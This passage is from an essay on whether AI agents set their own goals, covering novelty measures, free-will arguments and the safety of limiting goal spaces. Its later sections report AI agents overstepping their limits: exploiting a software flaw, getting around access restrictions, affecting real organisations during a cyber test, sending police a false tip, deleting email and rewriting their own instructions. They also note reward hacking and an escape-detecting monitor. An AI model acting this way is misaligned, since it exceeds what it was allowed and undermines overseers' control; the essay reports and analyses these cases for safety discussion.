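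A related measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an agent's decisions that fall into category i. *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) uses it to compare simulated game players. An agent that divides its decisions equally among eight activities scores 3 bits, the maximum possible with eight categories. But it could keep that score by repeating the same eight activities every day, without doing anything new. An agent that picks activities at random would also score very high, which is one reason the paper treats too much diversity as a fault.

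### Testing agents on other people's goals

Agents that pursue completely different things are hard to compare by counting their goals. Sigaud and colleagues describe a two-phase test that avoids this problem, and they credit it to Cartoni and Baldassarre's *Autonomous discovery of the goal space to learn a parameterized skill* (2018). In a long "intrinsic" phase, the agent explores without rewards, instructions or goals from outside. In an "extrinsic" phase, researchers test it on tasks that should represent everything it could be asked to do in that environment.

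*REAL-X* (2020) describes a robot competition that works this way. The robot first explores some objects, then must rearrange them to match 50 target layouts it did not know about beforehand. It can still learn during the test but has too little time to learn much, so its score mostly reflects what it learned while exploring.

The test measures how useful an agent's exploration was, and Sigaud and colleagues concede that it does not measure open-endedness itself. A robot that spent the intrinsic phase practising only layouts might beat one that invented a hundred games. The four tasks that Cloos and colleagues set their agents after thirty hours have the same limitation. The agent that drew figures got no credit for its variety in any of them.

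### Distances between texts

Researchers can also measure novelty with text embeddings, which don't require a list of categories or tasks. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. Researchers can then use the distance between two embeddings to measure how different the texts are.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, applied this to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people set up and steer. For each of 30,076 agents, they calculated three distances every week:

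- the average distance between the agent's own posts and comments
- the average distance from each of them to the five most similar ones by other agents
- the same distance to human writing on Reddit

Over the weeks, the agents' output became less varied, slightly more like that of other agents, and slightly less like the Reddit sample, though some agents stayed highly novel throughout. The measures can also disagree about a single agent, because an agent can write about many subjects that every other agent also covers, or keep repeating one idea that nobody else has.

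Lai and colleagues warn that these distances also reflect topic, genre, length and phrasing, so an agent that restated an old goal as a poem might seem to have a new one. Conversely, "keep the ball near the corner" and "keep the ball away from the corner" are opposite goals, but their embeddings may be close because they share most of their words.

Even a real difference may have no value. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compared agents' solutions to machine-learning problems with human ones, and examined 92 attempts that ranked in the top fifth for novelty but the bottom fifth for effectiveness. When agents refined their attempts, 53.8% became less novel at the next step, and the median change in effectiveness was zero.

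### Human and model judges

People can notice kinds of novelty that no formula covers, but they often disagree. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), five people rated the novelty of poster images. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the paper attributes to novelty being subjective. By the standard conversion, the reliability of one person's ratings would be only about 0.24.

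Senior practitioners who rated ideas for *FlexMind* (2025) agreed more closely (0.77), but they had first agreed on a definition of novelty and discussed examples. Some of their agreement may therefore have come from adopting a single standard, which makes raters judge more alike but doesn't show that the standard is right.

Expert review can also sharply reduce the number of results counted as novel. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analysed 252 solutions that agents produced for AI research problems. Only three (1.2%) were still labelled "novel" after manual review. Most solutions combined established techniques, and agents that departed from them were more likely to be exploiting a loophole in the test.

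Manual review is too slow for systems that produce thousands of outputs. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses a language model to judge the notes, plans and rules that agents leave for one another in a simulated world. The model compares each new text with all the earlier ones and scores its novelty from 0 to 5, so the first bulletin board scores higher than later copies. It also traces which earlier texts influenced each new one, because the researchers think open-endedness requires agents to keep and build on past inventions as well as make new ones.

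The researchers used a language model as the judge because a formula would require them to decide in advance which differences to count. The model is more flexible, but people still wrote its scale and instructions, and its training shaped what it rates as new. The researchers average several scores for each text, which reduces random variation but not any bias the scores share.

Another option is to measure what a judge learns instead of asking for its opinion. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) scores a creation by how much a particular program, the appraiser, gets better at predicting it by studying it. If the appraiser's error falls from 5 to 2, the score is 3. Random noise would score about 0, even though it contains the most information possible by Shannon's standard measure. This method comes close to measuring learnability, but an appraiser with different experience might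 give the same creation a different score.

### New goals and one's own goals

None of these measures can establish who a goal belongs to. If the girl's father finds her plans for tomorrow's game in a notebook, the game will no longer be new to him, but it will still be just as much hers. Her grandmother might have predicted it without the notebook, because she knows how much the girl loves pirates. In that case, the game is predictable because the girl has her own reason for choosing it.

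Moltbook provides some evidence that an agent's novelty can come from the person running it. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 people who ran agents there and surveyed 53 who ran distinctive ones. People with more novel agents tended to care about novelty, supply varied or unusual material, and change that material when the output became repetitive. The study cannot prove that this caused the novelty, but if it did, some of the most original agents on the network owed their originality to the people steering them.

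Whether an agent's goals are predictable is therefore weak evidence for or against the sceptical argument, even if many of them are surprising. Designers can fix a goal space without having thought of every goal in it, as they did with XLand.

If agency is relative to a frame, as Abel and colleagues argue, then whose goal it is may also depend on the observer, but for a different reason than novelty does. The father changed whether the game was new to him by reading a notebook, but nothing he reads could change the fact that the reason for the game came from his daughter.

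## Do humans also choose from a space they were given?

The girl who plays pirates has her own reason for the game, but she never chose to be a creature that enjoys pretending. The parity objection turns facts like this against the sceptical argument:

1. Evolution fixed what humans can represent and what they can enjoy.
2. No human chose any of this.
3. Humans still set at least some of their own goals.
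4. So an agent can set its own goals even though it chose neither its goal space nor its first standard for choosing among goals.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because one real case is enough to show that something is possible. It would not follow that the arm with the ball sets its own goals, since the sceptic could still deny this by finding some further difference between the arm and a person.

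The sceptic's narrower version of premise 2 applies when *someone* else fixed both the options and the standard. Evolution isn't someone, which is one difference between humans and AI agents, but whether it matters depends partly on what evolution gave us.

### How evolution could make play rewarding

Evolution plausibly made food enjoyable, but it is less obvious that it also made animals curious, because exploring an empty room provides no food. Some psychologists therefore thought that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food in the past.

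Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people learn to enjoy exploring because it leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that connection. Exploring also keeps its appeal, whereas a learned reward fades unless food keeps following it. They conclude that the interest in exploring evolved, and they used simulations to test whether selection for eating alone could produce it.

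Their model has one search inside another. The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning over a single agent's life. The outer search stands in for evolution and looks for the reward function whose agents do best:

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, F(h) is its fitness (the number of meals eaten), and E is the average over many lives in different environments. The agent learns only from r, so it can come to pursue things that F does not count.

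In one experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps among three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could detect it only by standing on it. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. The reward function could give weight to eating and to actions the agent had not recently taken in that place.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
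|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because it kept predicting worms where it had found them before. The agents that ate the most were rewarded far more for novelty than for eating.

In another experiment, two boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life and then began to hold food. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Under the best one, a hungry agent lost less reward when it had just opened a box (−0.01 per step) than at other times (−0.05). Agents with this reward function played with the empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived.

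These results partly support premise 1. The researchers decided what the reward could depend on, and they included novelty because they expected it to help. The simulations therefore show that selection can favour curiosity for its own sake, but not that human curiosity arose this way.

The winning reward functions also captured only what every environment had in common, such as the need to open boxes, and left the agent to learn details such as where the boxes were. Similarly, an inborn taste for novelty could lead different people to pursuits as unlike as beekeeping and theft. Unlike the simulated agents, which could not change their reward function, people seem able to reject some of the standards they grew up with.

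So premise 1 is too strong if it means that evolution fixed every standard an adult can use. Its claim about what humans can represent is also uncertain, since psychologists don't know how much infants' concepts can express. But the parity objection requires only that people start out with a goal space and a standard they did not choose, which is hard to deny.

### Does it matter that evolution has no plans?

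The arm's engineer intended it to move a ball, whereas evolution has no intentions. Philosophers of free will have invented cases that test whether this difference matters. Most concern moral responsibility for an act, but they also apply when the act is choosing a goal.

In a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele, the universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws allow only one future. A goddess called Diana assembles a zygote inside a woman called Mary. Diana knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing in thirty years' time, and she makes it for that reason. Suppose that what he does is resolve to learn the cello. Ernie is sane and thinks clearly, and nobody forces him. Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument that Mele builds on this story, which runs as follows:

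1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible.
2. In a deterministic universe, no normal zygote comes to exist in a significantly different way, as far as freedom and responsibility are concerned.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele is undecided about the first premise. Fischer argues against it by starting with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie when their contraception fails. Fischer thinks this accident has no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty. He thinks it would also make no difference if the parents had wanted a child, hoped for a certain kind of child, or even timed the conception to make sure Ernie would do that particular thing. He sees no reason why replacing the parents with Diana should matter. He admits that a reader who starts with Diana can reason in the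 opposite direction, and calls the result a stalemate.

The parity objection requires only a stalemate. Both sides agree that Diana's intention makes no difference to whether Ernie is free, and disagree only about whether he is. If they are right about her intention, an engineer's intention cannot be what prevents the arm from setting its own goals.

Some philosophers think that being subject to another agent's will is what undermines freedom. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024), De Marco and Cyr test this idea with two women. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values overnight with those of a killer. The next day she kills a neighbour. Many people judge that she is not responsible. A freak electromagnetic storm changes Natalie's values in the same way, and she also kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses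 Natalie too must have a reason other than manipulation, because no one manipulated her.

A rival explanation is that both changes bypassed the women's ability to examine their values and decide whether to keep them. This would also explain why the prisoner whom the warden secretly conditioned did not set his own goal, while a prisoner whose upbringing left him able to question it could set his own.

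Neither Diana nor the engineer bypassed an existing capacity, because Ernie had none when Diana created him and the arm had none when the engineer wrote its selection rule, before its first episode. But Ernie later became able to examine his values, which the arm never does. This difference would remain even if Diana had built the arm and Ernie had been conceived by accident.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes a sequence of four cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists trigger his selfish reasoning with a button. In the second, they have programmed him in advance to reason this way. In the third, a selfish society has raised him to do so. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no relevant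 difference between neighbouring cases, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them. Michael McKenna replies that we could just as well start from the fourth case, where an open-minded person should be undecided about Plum's responsibility, and remain undecided about the other three.

This series of cases is awkward for anyone who thinks that people set their own goals but designed agents cannot. Unlike the ordinary Plum, the programmed Plum has a designer, so anyone who holds this view has to explain at which step in the series Plum's goals become his own, and why.

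De Marco and Cyr report, however, that Fischer later came to think we react as we do to manipulated people because they lack autonomy, which he does not think responsibility requires. If Fischer is right, Ernie could be responsible for taking up the cello even if the goal is not fully his, so deciding whether Ernie is responsible would not settle whose goal it is.

### Dennett's survival robot

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett imagines someone who wants to reach the twenty-fifth century by staying frozen in a capsule until 2401. A capsule in a fixed building could not move out of the way if someone decided to build a freeway there. The safer plan is a giant robot that carries the capsule around, finds energy and avoids danger. The sleeper cannot give the robot orders, so it has to work out subsidiary goals for itself, in a world full of other people's robots. Some of those may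 be worth cooperating with, others will try to exploit it, and one might even persuade it to abandon its mission. By then its aims would be, in Dennett's words, "partly of its own devising".

Dennett argues that if the robot's states get all their meaning from the sleeper, however far the robot strays from the sleeper's aims, then all human meaning is borrowed from our genes, because our bodies began as machines for keeping genes safe until they could copy themselves. He would rather accept that the robot and the human both have real meaning. Each exists because of a project with other ends, but has become a source of its own purposes by dealing with the problems it met.

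Dennett complained in *Postscript, 1994* that philosophers dismissed this comparison although the biology behind it was not even controversial. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, points out that part of that biology is disputed. The comparison requires natural selection to explain human minds as a programmer's design explains a program, and Elliott Sober has argued that selection cannot explain why any individual has a trait. Suppose a mutation gives one of two brothers sharper eyes. The other brother dies young, and the survivor has a sharp-eyed daughter. Mutation and inheritance explain her eyesight, and the selection against her uncle adds nothing to that explanation. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects build up over many generations.

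Dennett's comparison may depend on which side of this dispute is right, but the parity objection does not, because the daughter did not choose the mutation, the selection, or her father.

The comparison gives much more reason to say that the robot sets its own goals than that the arm does. The robot can lose the goal its owner gave it and acquire another, while the arm always ranks targets by the same rule. Dennett thinks that simpler survival machines, such as plants, never redefine themselves the way the robot could.

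### A goal that nobody gave

Jaeger argues that organisms differ from algorithms because they make themselves. A cell produces its own proteins and membranes, assembles them, and maintains the conditions they need to work. Its primary goal is to keep doing this, and no one gave it that goal. An algorithm, by contrast, always acts on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, data and objectives. Jaeger and colleagues add that self-manufacture gives an organism its most basic standard, which is that the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive.

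If this is right, premise 1 of the parity objection is wrong about humans, since at least one human goal did not come from outside. But an agent can have a goal that nobody gave it without having set that goal itself. A bacterium, for example, never considered whether to stay alive, which puts it in much the same position as the girl who found that she enjoyed pretending.

It is also unclear how staying alive could be the basis for goals like chess or celibacy. Most people who play chess don't need it to survive. A celibate monk and his married brother may both live to ninety, so the standard of self-maintenance does not favour either life. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) made a related argument that self-production alone cannot make one situation better than another for a living thing, because being alive is all or nothing.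 He proposed that an organism must also detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act to correct this. That explains why being tired is worse than being rested, but it still does not favour either celibacy or marriage.

Other goals go against survival. A hunger striker may die for a cause, and that goal seems more clearly her own than the goal of eating. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice benefits an organism's offspring, relatives or other members of its species, and that suicide is a rare exception that takes great effort. But explaining a sacrifice by its benefit to relatives no longer appeals to the organism's own maintenance. It implies that the organism acts on behalf of something else, which is Jaeger's complaint about algorithms.

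Jaeger's best reply is that self-maintenance need not explain each goal. Perhaps nothing can matter to a being unless its own existence is at stake, but once some things matter to it, it can come to care about chess as well. This is a serious reason to doubt that today's machines have goals of their own. But it would apply to a machine with any goal space, even one the machine had built from nothing, so it doesn't refute the conclusion of the parity objection.

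### Parking in every space

Human goals are also varied, and many serve no obvious purpose. One man in south London spent six years trying to park in all 211 spaces at his local supermarket. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In Praise of Folly*, argue that people benefit from adopting even foolish goals, because a goal structures thinking and planning and can lead to ideas that outlast the goal. The people Davidson and colleagues asked to invent games also had no trouble thinking of goals.

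The man's goal could belong to a given space even though evolution cannot have selected for goals about supermarket car parks. XLand contains goals that its designers never thought of, and people can state new goals with old concepts. Many of those concepts came from other people, including the man's concepts of cars, supermarkets and completing a set.

An engineer could reproduce his behaviour without much difficulty by giving a robot car a goal space of 211 parking spaces and a sampler that preferred the ones it had visited least. The car would cover the whole car park, probably in less than six years. But it could not have created that goal space itself, as the man did when he looked at a car park he had used for shopping and decided that its spaces were a set worth completing.

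An agent on the simulated island did something similar when it turned eleven hills into its "Grand Slam". So the range of human goals distinguishes people from the arm much more clearly than from a language model. The model's range may come from the human writing it learned from, as much of the man's came from other people.

The number of goals someone can choose from is a poor test of whether the goal they choose is their own. The prisoner who missed the farm had only two hobbies to choose from, but gardening was still his own goal.

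### Both, neither, or a matter of degree

None of these differences shows that people escape the sceptical argument while every machine falls to it. That leaves three positions.

The easiest way to defend the view that people and machines both set their own goals is to say that a goal's origin never matters. De Marco and Cyr attribute a view of this kind to Harry Frankfurt, who thought that only what is going on in a person's head around the time of acting affects how free the act is. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that the conditioned prisoner set his own goal, and that Sally acted freely the morning after the psychologists' visit. They also need a condition that excludes a random number generator. If the condition is that the agent must recognize a reason for its goal, it also excludes the arm, and the view then covers only some machines.

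One could also deny premise 3 and say that nobody sets their own goals. Mickelson (2015) suggests a reading of Ernie's case on which he lacks free will because he did not create himself, not because of determinism. Nobody creates themselves, so nobody would have free will. Extending this to goals answers the parity objection, but the sceptical argument then applies to humans as much as to machines. Anyone who takes this view would also need new words for the difference between a diner who orders what she likes and a prisoner whose likes the warden has secretly arranged, because neither would count as setting their own goals.

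The remaining option is to treat setting one's own goals as a matter of degree. Dennett takes this line about meaning. The philosopher Fred Dretske had suggested to him that an artifact might acquire meaning of its own but could not have it from the moment of its creation. Dennett replied that looking for the moment when borrowed meaning becomes real is like looking for the first member of a species. For goals, the degrees need names, and the cases so far suggest at least four:

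| | The arm | An island agent | An adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms goals that nobody listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can revise its standard for choosing | No | Partly, by rewriting its notes | Partly, by questioning its upbringing |
| Can keep a goal that its standard has stopped favouring | Only until the episode ends | Unclear | Yes |
| Has to maintain itself to go on existing | No | No | Yes |

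This position fits the cases best, but it doesn't give a plain yes or no answer, and anyone who holds it has to say how much each row counts. An island agent is ahead of a newborn baby on the first two rows, because the baby cannot yet state a goal or question a standard. Anyone who finds that absurd will want to give the last row most of the weight, and will then have to explain how staying alive is relevant to chess.

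## Limiting the goal space as a safety measure

Whether or not the sceptical argument is right, a designed goal space has the practical advantage that people can inspect the goals before the agent adopts any of them. They cannot do this for an agent that may adopt any goal it can express in English. Some researchers therefore want to restrict what agents can aim at, while others think a restriction would have too many drawbacks or provide too little protection.

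### Checking every goal in advance

Suppose a household robot has 20 predicates, such as "the towel is on the stove" and "the mug is in the cupboard", and each of its goals combines one, two or three of them with "and". There are 20 possible goals with one predicate, 190 with two and 1,140 with three, for a total of 1,350. At one minute per goal, a person could review them all in about three working days.

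With 40 predicates, the total is 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,700 goals. Doubling the number of predicates produces almost eight times as many goals, and reviewing them takes more than four weeks. With 200 predicates, as in XLand, the review would take over ten years.

The reviewer can also veto goals in groups. Rejecting one of the 20 predicates removes 191 goals, because that predicate occurs alone, with each of the other 19, and with each of the 171 pairs they form. Rejecting only the combination of "the towel is on the stove" and "the stove is on" removes 19 goals.

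That veto prevents the robot from aiming to put a towel on a hot stove, but the robot may still put one there. If its goal is "the towel is on the stove", it succeeds whether the stove is on or off.

### Four places to set a limit

Limiting the goal space is only one way to restrict an agent that generates goals.

| What people limit | Effect on the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The goal space | It cannot represent some goals | Harmless goals disappear too |
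| Proposed goals | A filter rejects some before use | The filter makes mistakes |
| The selection criterion | The sampler rarely picks some goals | Rare goals still turn up |
| Actions | It cannot do certain things, whatever its goal | Someone has to foresee which actions are harmful |

Limiting the goal space works as a safety measure even if the sampler that picks goals from it is badly designed. But it can also rule out useful goals, since a robot with no predicate for the stove cannot aim to turn the stove on or off.

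Filtering the goals an agent proposes leaves the goal space open. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 goals, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will let through 5 harmful goals and reject 495 harmless ones. It may also do worse on unfamiliar goals, which an open space is meant to provide.

Changing the selection criterion makes harmful goals unlikely, but a sampler that picks a certain goal once in 10,000 draws on average still has a 63% chance of picking it at least once in 10,000 episodes. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that a search that learns by trying things has to find the good options without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a simple benchmark, they suggest asking a program to find as many novel ways of moving as it can without once testing one that crashes into a wall.

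Limits on actions address the towel problem directly, for example by cutting the power whenever cloth touches the stove, but someone has to anticipate the problem first.

### When the goal is harmless and the conduct is not

The arm with the ball can build a tower as a means to another goal, even though no tower is in its goal space. It can do damage in the same way. If a glass stands between the ball and its target, the arm gets the same score for pushing the ball through the glass as for going round it.

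Reviewing the goals does not reveal this, because each goal can be achieved in a huge number of ways. A robot that takes 20 steps, with six possible actions at each, can choose from 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, sequences of actions when pursuing any goal on the list. An engineer could add "and no glass is broken" to each goal, but would need a similar clause for everything else worth protecting.

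The robot can also satisfy the wording of a permitted goal in a way nobody intended. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever.

Recent incidents show that language-model agents' use of harmful means is a practical problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their browsing tool. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's view that most of the cases were "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A review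 of the tasks alone would probably have missed these cases, because the problem was how Claude pursued the tasks.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so the cases are evidence that such incidents happen but don't establish how often.

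Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In about a fifth of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organizations. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the rate is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

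A model might do this because it mistakes real computers for part of the exercise and so misreads a permitted goal, but that does not seem to be the whole explanation. In its September report on other incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic states that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation.

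In one case in the October report, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the police an invented tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

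The designers left the space of tasks open and prohibited only the harms they could think of. A short list of approved tasks would have prevented the false tip, but it would have defeated the purpose of the exercise, which was for the model to find tasks on pages nobody had chosen in advance.

Anthropic responded partly by limiting the model's actions. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures apply whatever the model is trying to achieve. However, switching off internet access has a drawback, because some of the tests included it on purpose so that researchers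 could grade Claude on real-world tasks.

### The case against letting agents invent goals

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, which keep producing things that are new to an observer. Their formal argument concerns how long a safety check remains valid. An observer who has watched the system until time t estimates the risk of a later artifact A, such as a new goal, as

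R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

Here h(A) is the harm the artifact does, E is the expected value, and M_t is the observer's model of the system at time t. The artifact passes if its estimated risk is no more than a threshold, ε. Certification fails if one artifact passes and a later one does not:

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε, where t < t′ < t*

This formula defines a failure but doesn't prove that one must occur. Open-endedness requires artifacts that become harder to predict, but a program that composed increasingly surprising melodies might never harm anyone. The formula also uses the observer's model at time t for both estimates, so it describes a danger that the observer can already predict, which is less worrying than one that the observer's estimate misses.

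If an agent keeps inventing new kinds of goals, checking its past goals gives only weak evidence about its later ones. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen goals that an agent has invented and find none harmful. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its later goals will be harmful, but only if those goals come from the same distribution as the ones they checked. New kinds of goals break that assumption.

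Sheth and colleagues support their case with two incidents involving OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. In the first, an agent was working through someone's email when its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask before acting. It began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the second, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. They take the first account from a news article and the second from an online guide to agent permissions, so both are weaker evidence than a documented investigation.

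The email case is evidence that long-running agents are unpredictable, but not that inventing goals makes them unpredictable, because the agent was still pursuing its task. The second case bears more directly on goal-setting, because an agent that can revise its own standard can more plausibly be said to set its own goals. Such revisions also mean that a review of the agent's old standard soon goes out of date. If Totschnig is right that a general AI could reject the final goal it was given, checking that goal would not be enough either.

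A fixed list of goals does not fully prevent this kind of drift. "Clear the table" may be a safe goal for a robot that can only carry one mug at a time, but become dangerous once the robot learns to tip the table over.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace. Small differences early on can have large effects later, so researchers may be unable to repeat a run or work out why it ended as it did. The difficulty depends on the design. Cloos and colleagues could trace some of their island agents' behaviour to particular beliefs because the agents' notes were in English. Finding a particular belief in a neural network's connections would be much harder.

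### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues explain why designers have so little control over an open-ended search. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives the algorithm follows, and the incentives the resulting agents acquire. The explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the objective in ordinary machine learning, but in open-ended search it is often a guess about what will lead to good results. For example, someone who wants a versatile robot may reward learning progress and hope that the robot becomes versatile. They compare this designer to the regulator of an economy.

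Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which rewarded humans for surviving and reproducing. Humans acquired desires that usually served this end, then learned to satisfy those desires without serving it, as they do with birth control. Although a safety engineer would call that a failure, Ecoffet and colleagues think that nearly everything of moral worth in human life depends on people having gone beyond what evolution rewarded. They leave open whether machines that went beyond what they were rewarded for would respect human beings.

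Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads devastated other wildlife and did not control it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few confident recommendations.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reach a firmer conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank AI agents by how much control people give them, with systems that write and run their own code at the top, and argue that the risks to people grow with each level.

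Their ranking concerns control over what a system does, not where its goals come from. A coding agent with one assigned goal and free use of a computer can do far more damage than the arm, which picks its own targets but can do little except move a ball. Limiting an agent's goal space would therefore not be enough to meet their concern. Their conclusion also requires a judgement about benefits, because risk could rise with autonomy and still not outweigh the benefits at the highest level.

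### What bounded agents fail to discover

A bound also limits what an agent can learn. AdA was trained on XLand's successor, which had 25 billion task variants, but the agent's novelty still levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of its neural network and partly to the limited richness of the tasks. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised the best human players, but only in Go. Hughes and colleagues accept that the fixed rules helped by making the search manageable, but they object that self-play within one game cannot lead to discoveries that combine ideas from distant fields.

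They then argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it would have to find solutions no human could. Someone who fears such an intelligence could accept this argument and take it as a reason to keep goal spaces bounded. Hughes and colleagues would reply that humanity needs open-ended discovery to manage its risks, much as societies keep developing new institutions to govern increasingly capable people. They also want the discoveries to remain understandable to humans, since a system with a better memory than ours might keep learning from its own work long after we could no longer follow it.

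Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share. The first society may publish instructions for a weapon, while the second will probably make slow progress.

Sheth and colleagues think the conflict is unavoidable, and that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. They do not prove this, and it seems too strong, because a more accurate filter could make an agent safer without making it slower or less inventive. Their practical advice, which does not depend on this claim, is to give agents more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery, where a failure could be severe or irreversible. They also accept that open-ended methods can make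 other AI systems safer by finding failures that a fixed set of tests would miss.

### Widening the space gradually

A goal space can be expanded gradually under review, which is a middle option between a fixed space and an unlimited one. The household robot could start with 20 predicates and gain a new one only after a review. The twenty-first predicate would add 211 goals, which one person could check in about three and a half hours at the earlier rate of one a minute. The reviews get longer as the space grows, since the forty-first predicate would add 821 goals, but each is still far shorter than reviewing the whole space again.

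Sheth and colleagues suggest a similar approach for spaces that have no list of goals. The agent explores only within a distance ε of behaviour known to be safe. If the set of safe behaviours is fixed, the agent never gets further than ε from where it began. But if each new behaviour joins the set after passing a test, the agent can go further. With an ε of 5 cm, an arm can be a metre away after 20 steps. Each step would be small, so the tests would have to detect danger that builds up gradually.

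Another approach lets the robot invent goals but ties them to what people want. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*. Their framework has three levels. A purpose is what designers or users want from the robot. A desire is the robot's internal representation of that purpose, general enough to apply in many settings. A goal is a particular state of the robot's surroundings that would help satisfy the desire.

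For example, a user's purpose might be a tidy kitchen. The robot would represent this as a desire for things to be in their places, then work out for itself that in this kitchen the mugs belong on the hooks. It could practise hanging up mugs even if nobody had listed that goal, and it would have little reason to practise stacking them into towers.

Baldassarre and colleagues developed the framework mainly to stop robots from learning skills that are useless to their owners. It could also make harmful goals less likely if the robot's desire matches the purpose. They recognize that ensuring this match is a problem in its own right. The robot must also connect a general desire to the right states in a new place and decide what to do when two desires conflict.

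The robot's options would be open, but people would still set the standard for choosing among them. In that respect, it resembles the agent Dennis imagined, which works out for itself how to serve humanity. The robot would also need limits on its actions, because it could otherwise tidy the kitchen by throwing away the dishes.
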